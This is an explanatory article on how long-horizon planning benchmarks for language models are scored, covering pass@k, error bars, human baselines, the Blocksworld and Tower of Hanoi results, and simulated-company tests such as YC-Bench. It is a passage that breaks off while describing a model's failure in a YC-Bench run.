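# Measuring long-horizon planning and reasoning in frontier language models: benchmarks, Elo ratings and comparison with people

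## How a test of planning or reasoning produces a score

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a short word or part of one) at a time, after training on a very large amount of writing and computer code. Developers and outside testers measure these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks of planning and reasoning contain tasks that take several dependent steps, such as rearranging blocks into a required stack, answering a graduate-level science question or writing a program for a contest problem. Testers mostly apply them to frontier models, the most capable models at a given date.

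Many results are percentages of tasks solved. Others place the model on a scale based on people, such as an Elo rating or a time horizon. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two contestants' ratings predicts which one will do better. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take to do it, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. Both kinds of score depend on choices about software, attempts, checking and human participants that headlines usually omit.

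### From prompt to score

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. One requires a function that takes a non-empty list of whole numbers and returns the sum of the odd numbers in even positions. The prompt, which is the text the model receives, consists of the function's first line, that one-sentence description and a few worked examples. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the right answer is 12, because Python counts positions from zero, which puts 5 and 7 at the even positions 0 and 2.

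The model continues this text with code. At each point it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one of them at random, so one run may give a working function and the next a faulty one. A complete answer drawn in this way is a sample. (A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the likeliest token.)

The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that gives a model prompts, tools, memory and retries. For HumanEval, it only assembles the prompt, collects tokens until the function ends and passes the code on. An agent is a model that acts over many turns by running commands or operating websites. Its harness executes each command, returns the output to the model, shortens the record when it grows too long, and may retry a failed step. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, therefore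 treats an agent's result as a joint result of the harness and the model.

The last component is the verifier, a program that checks whether an answer, plan or piece of code is correct. HumanEval's verifier runs the function in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where bad code can do no harm, and applies unit tests (7.7 per problem on average). Each test supplies an input and checks the output. A sample scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, and the benchmark score is the average over problems. Chen and colleagues preferred testing the code to comparing it with a reference solution because very different programs can do the same job.

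Other tasks need different verifiers. One example in the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) testing software is a short story in which someone moves a pair of boots from a bathtub to a pantry. The question is where the boots were at the beginning, and a second language model judges whether the reply agrees with the stored answer, "bathtub". For an agent, the verifier usually checks the final state of the environment. In Anthropic's example, an agent may finish by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

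Verifiers sometimes fail correct work and pass incorrect work. Anthropic describes a flaw in which a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests check only one location, so a correct script can fail. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, cites a manual inspection of successful repairs on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real faults reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. About 31% of those repairs had passed only because the tests were too weak to establish whether they were correct.

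The computing resources available to an agent can also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, that varied only these resources, keeping the model, harness and tasks the same. Agents scored 6 percentage points higher with the most generous setting than with the tightest. Up to about three times the recommended level, extra resources mainly prevented crashes and hardly changed the score. Beyond that, agents could use new approaches, such as installing large software packages, which in effect made it a different test.

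### Three kinds of length

Writers often use "long-horizon" loosely, confusing three properties that Chen, Wang and Qu separate. A task's horizon is the number of sequential decisions or actions between its start and completion. A model's context length is the number of tokens it can attend to at once. The whole system has long-term memory if information from one step or session remains available in a later one.

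Context length, long-term memory and the ability to complete long tasks vary independently. A harness can take a model with a short context through a task of many steps by summarising the earlier steps and discarding the full record, though this may lose something that a later step needs. A model with a very large context has no long-term memory if every session starts blank. An assistant that stores a user's preferences between short conversations has long-term memory even if it is never given a long task. A high score on a test of one property is therefore weak evidence about the other two.

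### Making a plan and carrying it out

A model can fail a long task because it chose the wrong steps or because it made a mistake carrying out the right ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) distinguish planning (deciding what steps to take, and in what order) from execution (carrying them out). To test execution alone, they give the model the plan. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. Because the model doesn't have to choose the steps or recall facts from training, its errors are errors of execution.

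Small error rates compound over many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never recovers from a mistake, it completes t steps with probability p^t. At 99% per step, a run of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time. The chance of success falls to one half at ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is about 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of 0.9 percentage points, which would barely show on a test of single steps, therefore makes the run a model can complete half the time about ten times longer.

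The formula is only a guide. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step changes over a long run, and they note that models may also correct their own mistakes. Chen, Wang and Qu regard the assumption that errors are independent as a useful starting point that the evidence has not confirmed.

Harnesses often alternate planning and execution, having the model plan one step, act, look at the result and plan again. Others have the model commit to a complete plan and then follow it. According to Chen, Wang and Qu, committing early suits environments predictable enough for the plan to hold until the end. A benchmark that records only the final outcome cannot distinguish a bad plan from a mistake in carrying out a good one. It also cannot show how much of a success is due to the model and how much to the harness, which the survey describes as the most consequential open measurement problem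 in the field.

### pass@1 and pass@k

Because answers vary from sample to sample, a score needs to come with the number of attempts behind it. pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A tester could estimate pass@k by drawing k samples per problem and checking whether any of them passes, but that estimate is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number of samples n, count the c correct ones, and compute

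pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. Averaging the result over all problems gives the benchmark's pass@k.

If 3 of 10 samples are correct, the fraction of wrong samples is 7/10, so pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 30%. For k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only wrong answers, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

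Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut of putting the 30% into 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives 83%, is biased. The result is too low on average because the formula applies to samples that are each put back before the next is drawn, so the same wrong answer can turn up several times in a group.

According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the estimator requires that the n samples be independent draws for the same prompt and that n be reasonably large relative to k. Ten samples would be few in practice, and Chen and colleagues drew 200 per problem. *Beyond Pass@k* also warns against using the number of unit tests as n, because those tests all check the same attempt.

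The pass@k score describes how a model would do if a perfect judge, who knows the tests, picked the best of its k answers. A programmer with a thorough test suite has something close to such a judge. For someone who wants a single suggestion from an autocomplete tool, pass@1 is more relevant. When users expect consistent service, Anthropic points to a stricter measure, pass^k, which is the chance that all k attempts succeed. If the true success rate is 30%, five attempts all succeed about 0.2% of the time.

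Extra attempts also use more computation. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, whether for longer reasoning or for more attempts. A comparison between two models means little if one of them used far more of it.

### How much of a score is chance

A benchmark contains only some of the questions that its makers might have written. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random draw from a much larger pool, which allows the use of ordinary survey statistics. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, and each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of the score is

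sqrt(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the observed score and the score the model would get on the whole pool of questions from which the test was drawn. For a score of 90% on 200 questions, it is sqrt(0.9 × 0.1/200), or about 2.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 86% to about 94%.

Suppose that a rival model scores 88% on a benchmark of the same size. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, here about 3.1 points, so a two-point lead means little. A lead of that size would need roughly 1,900 questions to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. When both models answer the same questions, Miller recommends a more precise method, subtracting their scores question by question. Questions that are hard for one model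 tend to be hard for others, so part of the random error cancels. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores, the standard error of the difference drops to about 2.2 points, which is still too large for a two-point lead to be significant.

The simple formula can also underestimate the standard error when answers are not independent, as when a benchmark has several questions about one passage or the same question in several languages. On one reading-comprehension test, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one from the simple formula. Asking every question several times and averaging the results reduces the randomness from sampling the model's answers, but not the randomness from which questions ended up in the benchmark.

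*evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, re-analyses a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking are not statistically significant. Differences in hardware are another source of error, in addition to sampling. For coding agents, Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead below 3 points until the testers have documented and matched their set-ups.

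### Saturation and contamination

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. A model that scores 98% on 200 questions gets only four wrong, and some of those may be errors in the answer key. The highest achievable score can be far below 100%. Chen, Wang and Qu cite a study of AndroidControl, a test for agents that operate a graphical interface, in which ambiguities and factual errors in the benchmark held the top scores near 60%. Developers can still run a saturated benchmark after each change to check that nothing has broken.

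Even below the ceiling, scores are better for ranking models than for measuring how far apart they are. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares benchmarks with school exams. A pupil who scores 6 out of 10 is probably better at mathematics than one who scores 4, but nobody would call the first pupil 50% better. Nor does a rise from 40% to 60% show how much a model has improved, since the questions it newly gets right may be much harder or much easier than the earlier ones.

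A test is contaminated when the model has seen the problems or their solutions in training, or can find the solutions during the test. Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because their model had trained on a large fraction of GitHub, where more than ten public repositories held solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces. Leaks during the test are harder to anticipate. In the SWE-bench inspection that Chen, Wang and Qu cite, about 33% of the successful repairs involved a fix already present in the bug report or the comments under it. A contaminated score may reflect recall of a solution, which readers cannot detect from the score alone. The most direct protection is prospective evaluation, which tests the model on problems that were not public when the developer finalized it.

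### Human baselines

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what a report should disclose about one. They wrote for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, but the items apply to any benchmark:

- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the testers recruited them
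- how much time they had, and how much they used
- which tools and resources they could use
- what pay or other incentive they had to do well
- how their test differed from the model's

To this a reader should add whether failed attempts count.

Many reports give almost no information about how people were tested. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduce benchmarks of questions about images. They found no human baseline in 52 of them, and only one report stated a time limit for its human participants. They then tested people on ten such benchmarks. Some participants saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, while others read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. On one benchmark, human accuracy differed by 24 points between these conditions. Of the 20 models in the study, 13 outscored the people who had only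 a glimpse, and 6 outscored those who read the question first and had unlimited time. Image questions are an extreme case, since a glimpse has no close equivalent in a programming contest, but the comparison shows how much a claim of "above human level" can depend on the conditions in which people are tested.

Even a well-documented human baseline depends on which tasks are kept in the test. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), four people attempted each task at their own pace, with a scratchpad but no calculator, search engine or AI help. The testers logged the times and had a reviewer examine the errors. On the original 315 tasks, individuals answered correctly 80.3% of the time. The testers then removed every task that fewer than three of the four people had solved, along with others. On the remaining 136 tasks the figure was 90.8%, higher because the selection had removed the tasks on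 which people did worst.

Comparisons with people depend on which tools they can use and how testers combine their results. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) gave two people per task a soft limit of four hours and let them use an AI coding assistant, so its baseline measures people working with AI. *TasteVal* (2026) recruited 24 specialists, paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and used the best human attempt on each task as the expert baseline. This is a demanding standard, closer to pass@k than to pass@1. Older language benchmarks often took a majority vote among several annotators, which measures the group's accuracy rather than an individual's. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reviews such baselines and reports average pay as low as $3.60 an hour for some of the work, against $23.75 elsewhere.

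Failed attempts matter most when the baseline is a length of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, draws many of its human times from 286 successful attempts out of about 460. The excluded attempts include failures, attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools, and attempts on tasks outside the study. Pay contributed to the failures because contractors earned bonuses for success and speed. Someone stuck on a task therefore had a reason to guess, or to give up and move on to a more profitable one. Counting only the successes makes the tasks look shorter than they are, and the bias is largest for the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

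## Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi: plans a program can check

In Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, a short program can decide with certainty whether a proposed plan works, and another can generate new puzzles of any size. Researchers have used such puzzles since 2022 to test whether language models can plan. In about four years, the models went from failing most of the puzzles to roughly matching specialised planning software. In 2025, tests with a related puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, started a dispute about what it means when a model fails a long task.

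### A planning problem and its checker

A classical planning problem consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. A state is a list of the facts that are true at a given moment, such as "the red block is on the table". Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can be taken, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action's preconditions are true when it is taken and the goal is true at the end. The solver knows all the facts from the start, and no action has a random effect. Planning researchers usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation that planning programs can read.

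In Blocksworld, a hand moves one block at a time. It can pick up a block from the table, put it down on the table, unstack it from another block or stack it on another block. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it. To pick up a block, the hand must be empty and the block must be clear and on the table. To stack a block on another block, the hand must be holding it and the other block must be clear.

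Suppose that an orange block is on a red one and a blue block stands alone on the table. The goal is a tower with red on blue and blue on orange. This plan works:

| Step | Action | Preconditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack orange from red | hand empty, orange clear and on red | hand holds orange |
| 2 | Put down orange | hand holds orange | all three blocks on the table |
| 3 | Pick up blue | hand empty, blue clear and on the table | hand holds blue |
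| 4 | Stack blue on orange | hand holds blue, orange clear | blue on orange |
| 5 | Pick up red | hand empty, red clear and on the table | hand holds red |
| 6 | Stack red on blue | hand holds red, blue clear | red on blue, blue on orange |

The order of the steps matters. If a solver stacked the red block on the blue one right after step 2, it would achieve half of the goal, but it could not then pick up the blue block without first taking the red one off again.

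A validator is a verifier for plans, and it makes the checks listed in the table. The one in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) reads each action, tests its preconditions against the current state, and tests at the end whether the goal holds. A single impossible action makes the whole plan invalid. Other studies use VAL, a standard validator from planning research.

### PlanBench and Mystery Blocksworld

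*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) turned such problems into a benchmark for language models. (The later PlanBench-XL tests tool use.) PlanBench's most widely used part is a set of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. The model receives the rules in plain English, often with one solved example, and writes a plan. Software translates the plan into formal actions for the validator. If the software can't extract a plan, the answer counts as wrong.

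A plan counts as correct even if it is longer than necessary. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) has to put an orange block on a red one. Its plan unnecessarily takes the red block off a blue one and uses six actions when four would be enough, but it still passes.

The benchmark also has versions that rename the actions and relations but keep the same logic. In Mystery Blocksworld, "attack" means picking up a block, "feast" means unstacking one block from another, and "craves" replaces "is on top of". Another version uses random strings of letters and digits as names. These versions are exactly as easy as the original for a planning program, because it uses only the preconditions and effects of each action.

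If a language model does worse on the renamed problems, its success on the originals must have depended partly on the names. It may have seen many worked block puzzles in training and be reproducing their patterns. The familiar words may also help it keep track of the puzzle's state, as they would help a person. The drop alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the ordinary problems. On the renamed ones, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.3% with the misleading words and 2% with random strings. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, later added a translation of the Mystery words to the prompt. GPT-4 still solved only 10%, although a model that could translate the problem and then solve it should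 have come close to its ordinary score.

An earlier version of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) tested 50 people on ordinary Blocksworld. Each attempted one problem after a practice problem, with a bonus for a valid plan, and most succeeded. They did not attempt the Mystery version, so the study doesn't show how much the renaming would hurt a human solver.

### o1-preview and longer plans

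OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was an early reasoning model, meaning that it wrote out long working before its answer. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested it within a week of its release. It solved 97.8% of the 600 ordinary problems, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model. On Mystery Blocksworld it solved 52.8%.

The Mystery wording had been public for some time, so they also made a new version with random strings as names, and the model solved 37.3% of it. That prompt used PDDL instead of English, so the new names alone may not explain the further drop.

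The ordinary problems need between 2 and 16 steps. o1-preview solved 23.6% of 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps. Most of the ones it solved needed fewer than 28 steps. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports that accuracy began to fall once plans exceeded about 10 steps. The early version of the model seemed to have a cap on its reasoning tokens, which may have lowered these scores.

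o1-preview also had trouble recognising impossible problems. When the testers made 100 of the small problems unsolvable by adding a contradictory goal, it identified 27 of them and wrote out a complete, necessarily wrong plan for 54. With random names it also declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. Fast Downward, an ordinary planning program, solved every problem in all three 600-problem sets in about a quarter of a second each. The model took 40 seconds or more on average and cost about $42 per hundred problems.

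### Planning results in 2025 and 2026

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) report the best results since then in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They tested models as recent as Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the rules and the problem in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, but no tools. VAL checked the plans.

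For comparison, they ran three planning programs with 30 minutes per problem. The table includes the strongest, Scorpion Maidu, and LAMA, a common baseline. The figures are problems solved out of 360:

| Solver | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 |
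| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 problems is about 3 percentage points. Treating the two sets of results as independent samples gives a standard error of about 3.5 points for the difference, so the results are better evidence of parity than of a win. Relative performance also varied widely by domain. In Spanner, where the action patterns are repetitive, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 30. In Rovers, a resource-management domain, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

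A long plan can be easy to find. In Blocksworld, Gemini often moved every block to the table and then built the required stacks from scratch. This wastes moves but always works, and the test accepted any valid plan. GPT-5's longest valid plan had 1,729 steps and was for Miconic, a domain about controlling a lift. Finding the shortest plan is much harder. The study did not test this, and according to Corrêa and colleagues, planning programs keep a decisive advantage at it.

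Gemini's visible reasoning showed that, even with random names, it often recognised four of the domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone. Familiarity could explain some of its success on those four. It never recognised the other four. But its net loss with random names was seven problems in each group, so recognition probably doesn't explain much of the score.

The random names did make the model use far more reasoning tokens, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, which tests models on Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, allows at most 2,048 output tokens. A model could score low under the smaller limit just because it ran out of tokens.

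### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Output limits were also central to the most public argument about these tests. The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, with a stack of discs of different sizes on the first. The solver must move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to the third peg, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs need 2^n − 1 moves, and ten discs need 1,023.

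In June 2025 a team at Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported tests on this puzzle and three others:

- Checkers Jumping, in which red and blue pieces swap sides along a single row
- River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present
- Blocks World, a version of the block puzzle above

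"The Illusion of Thinking" used puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules. It compared reasoning models with matching models that answer without first writing out long reasoning, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" switched on and off. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens and no tools, and a simulator checked every move.

On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models were ahead at medium sizes. At larger sizes, accuracy fell to zero for both kinds, and in the Tower of Hanoi the collapse began at seven or eight discs. Near that point the reasoning models started to use fewer tokens, although they were well below their token limit. Including the solution procedure in the prompt made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches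 "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply drafted largely by the model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests and raised three main objections.

1. Long answers run into output limits. At roughly 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens have room for the 4,095 moves of 12 discs but not for the 8,191 moves of 13. Some models wrote that they were stopping to avoid making the answer too long.
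2. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, River Crossing has no solution. The Apple team had included such cases and counted them as failures.
3. When asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, several models produced a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen had run too few trials for a firm success rate.

The token limit, the first objection, explains less of the collapse than it seems to. In an early version of the reply, Lawsen estimated that models would reach the limit at about seven discs, assuming that they write out the whole list of moves again at every step. Readers pointed out that they don't, and Lawsen accepted in the revised reply that the collapse comes well before the limit. Lawsen then attributed it to models cutting their answers short.

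The Apple team also revised its paper, removing the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. The team also reported that the first wrong move typically occurred around move 40 of 255 with eight discs, and within roughly the first 100 moves with ten. A model that only stopped early would leave an incomplete list of correct moves, so an illegal move at step 40 is a different kind of failure.

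Code for a famous puzzle is probably in the training data. Writing the program shows that a model can produce the procedure, but doesn't show whether it can carry out several hundred moves by itself.

Two later studies tested the output-limit explanation. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each prompt from the position the model had reached. It still began to fail at around eight discs. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) allowed 30,000 tokens for puzzles of up to eight discs. No answer was cut off, which again suggests the failures had some other cause.

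The second objection was correct for River Crossing. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a four-seat boat, which takes about 200 crossings, but struggled with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat. With four seats, a simple routine works for any number of pairs: two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. With three seats, there are few safe moves, and the solver has to search for them. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

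Apple's river-crossing results for six or more pairs are therefore invalid, but the models of the time did fail the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs. They failed mainly at execution, making illegal moves even with the procedure in the prompt, so the result is weak evidence about whether they can devise a plan. Whether it indicates a fundamental barrier depends on how errors accumulate over a long task.

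### How errors compound

If each step succeeds independently with probability p and the model never recovers from a mistake, n steps succeed with probability p^n, as before. Setting p^n = 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the length that it completes half the time,

n = ln(0.5)/ln(p),

which is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate when errors are rare.

Applied to the Tower of Hanoi, the formula gives:

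| Discs | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move | Accuracy per move needed for 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 97.8% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 99.73% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 99.93% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 99.99993% |

In the Tower of Hanoi, a constant error rate per move can produce a sharp drop in accuracy as discs are added, so such a drop isn't evidence of a sudden loss of ability. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve the puzzle 53% of the time with six discs, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and less than 1% with nine, because each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves.

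The formula's assumption that accuracy per move is constant may not hold. If it did, the first error should come at about the same point whatever the number of discs. In the Apple tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten discs but failed before move 50 with twelve. Chen, Wang and Qu list as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

One reason accuracy changes is that a model can execute later steps less reliably, as the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues shows. The task gives the model the plan and tests only execution. Qwen3-32B, an open model answering without reasoning text, was almost perfect on the first step, but its accuracy per step declined, so its chance of an error-free run fell below half within 15 steps.

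To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong. Even with a fully correct history, smaller models were less accurate at step 100 than at the start, a decline that larger models mostly avoided. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, even in models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make a mistake after seeing its own earlier ones.

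Errors are therefore not independent. This particular dependence doesn't affect the chance of a perfect run, because such a run has no earlier errors. It matters more for tasks where a small mistake is tolerable, because one mistake makes others more likely. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect.

Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could carry out in a single answer. At a required success rate of 80%, GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without reasoning text, DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. If accuracy per step were constant, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps. Addition is an easy case, though, because a model can add the numbers in groups and in any order, whereas each Hanoi move depends on the position left by the previous one.

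The formula is even less accurate when the model has to find the plan itself. o1-preview solved 97.8% of the small Blocksworld problems but only 23.6% of those requiring plans of 20 to 40 steps. If all the small problems needed only two steps, the assumption that gives the lowest accuracy per step, that accuracy would be about 98.9%. The formula would then predict 64% success even on plans of 40 steps. Larger problems evidently require harder choices at each step, as well as more steps.

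Some steps are also much harder than others. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the solution procedure and asked for one move per call, with only the current position as context. In the Tower of Hanoi, errors were uncommon at every step. In Checkers Jumping, most moves were almost always right, but on larger boards o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few moves wrong more than half the time. Average accuracy doesn't show how errors are distributed, which affects how often a model completes the task. A model that averages 99% accuracy over 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time if its errors are evenly spread, but never if it always fails the same step.

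This difference also decides whether repeated attempts help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a harness for the Tower of Hanoi that makes a separate call for every move and includes the procedure each time. It samples several answers and accepts the first one to lead every other by k votes. If an answer is right with probability p, the samples are independent and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right one with probability

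1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

At 99.9% accuracy and a margin of three votes, the chance of a wrong decision is about one in a billion. The harness also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these were more often wrong. Using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning, it solved the 20-disc puzzle in more than a million moves without an error. This is strong evidence against a fundamental limit at eight discs, although the result depended on the harness as much as on the model.

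Even there, two wrong answers on the same move were more common than they would be if errors were independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. The problem is much worse in Checkers Jumping, because a majority vote on a hard step selects the wrong answer. With voting, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 pieces a side, 16% with 12 and none with 13.

Pushkin and Abbé therefore had the model work out the next eight moves whenever its answers for a single move disagreed. A wrong move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. The vote also included predictions that started from the previous position. This way, o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles with 13 pieces a side, and GPT-5.2 solved 80% of those with 17, which take at least 323 moves.

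## Simulated companies and terminal tasks: hundreds of steps in one run

The manager of a company has to act without knowing which customers are reliable, and may learn only months later that an early decision was a mistake, whereas a Blocksworld solver has all the facts from the start. Since 2025, several groups have built simulations that put language models in the manager's position for hundreds of steps. Many score a model by how much money it has at the end.

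Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, released an early simulated-company benchmark called Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a vending machine business. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) builds on it and gives models a startup to run for a simulated year.

### A year in charge of a startup

The company in YC-Bench starts with $200,000 and eight employees, whom the model can't replace. The company earns money only by completing tasks for six clients. Each task has a reward, an amount of work in one of four fields (such as research or data engineering) and a deadline that starts when the company accepts the task. Employees work at different speeds in different fields.

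At the start of a turn, the model receives a short summary with the date, the company's cash, its monthly payroll, the number of active tasks and recent events. It must use commands to see anything else, such as the tasks on offer or its record with each client. It can then accept tasks, assign employees and start the work. The model decides when to advance the clock, which jumps to the next event, such as a payday. The run ends after a year, or earlier if cash falls below zero.

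About a third of the clients are traps. After the company accepts one of their tasks, the simulator at least triples the work, which makes the deadline nearly impossible to meet. If the company misses it, it is fined 35% of the advertised reward and loses some of its reputation. These clients offer good rewards and aren't labeled, so the model has to identify them from its own failures.

Other consequences take months to appear. Each successful task builds trust with the client, which can eventually halve the work on that client's later tasks, but it slightly reduces trust with all other clients. It also raises the pay of everyone who worked on the task, so the payroll keeps growing. A company does better and better by concentrating on one or two good clients, but its costs may outgrow its income if it spreads its work widely.

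The harness keeps only the last 20 turns of the conversation. The model has to write anything it needs for longer, such as the name of a bad client, in a scratchpad that the harness includes on every turn.

He and colleagues tested 12 models from early 2026, with three runs each. Each run used a different seed, a number that fixes the simulator's random choices. Five models ended above $200,000 on average, but only three did so consistently, and 14 of the 36 runs ended in bankruptcy. The table shows the top three and four others:

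| Model | Average final funds | Bankrupt runs | Cost of running the model, per run | Scratchpad entries per 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | 0 of 3 | $86.07 | 5.6 |
| GLM-5 | $1.21 million | 0 of 3 | $7.62 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | over $1 million | 0 of 3 | $23.08 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0 of 3 | $1.83 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | 2 of 3 | $18.06 | 4.6 |
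| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $200,000 | 2 of 3 | $7.36 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | 2 of 3 | $5.03 | 0.4 |

GLM-5, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, earned almost as much as Claude Opus 4.6 at about an eleventh of the cost. He et al. call scratchpad use the strongest predictor of success, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in its scratchpad more often than GLM-5 and still went bankrupt twice.

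### How Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed

On turn 7 of one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a correct rule for accepting tasks: the work required, divided by the employees' combined speed, must be less than the hours left before the deadline. It also wrote that it should do one task at a time. On turn 8, it accepted four tasks without inspecting any of them.

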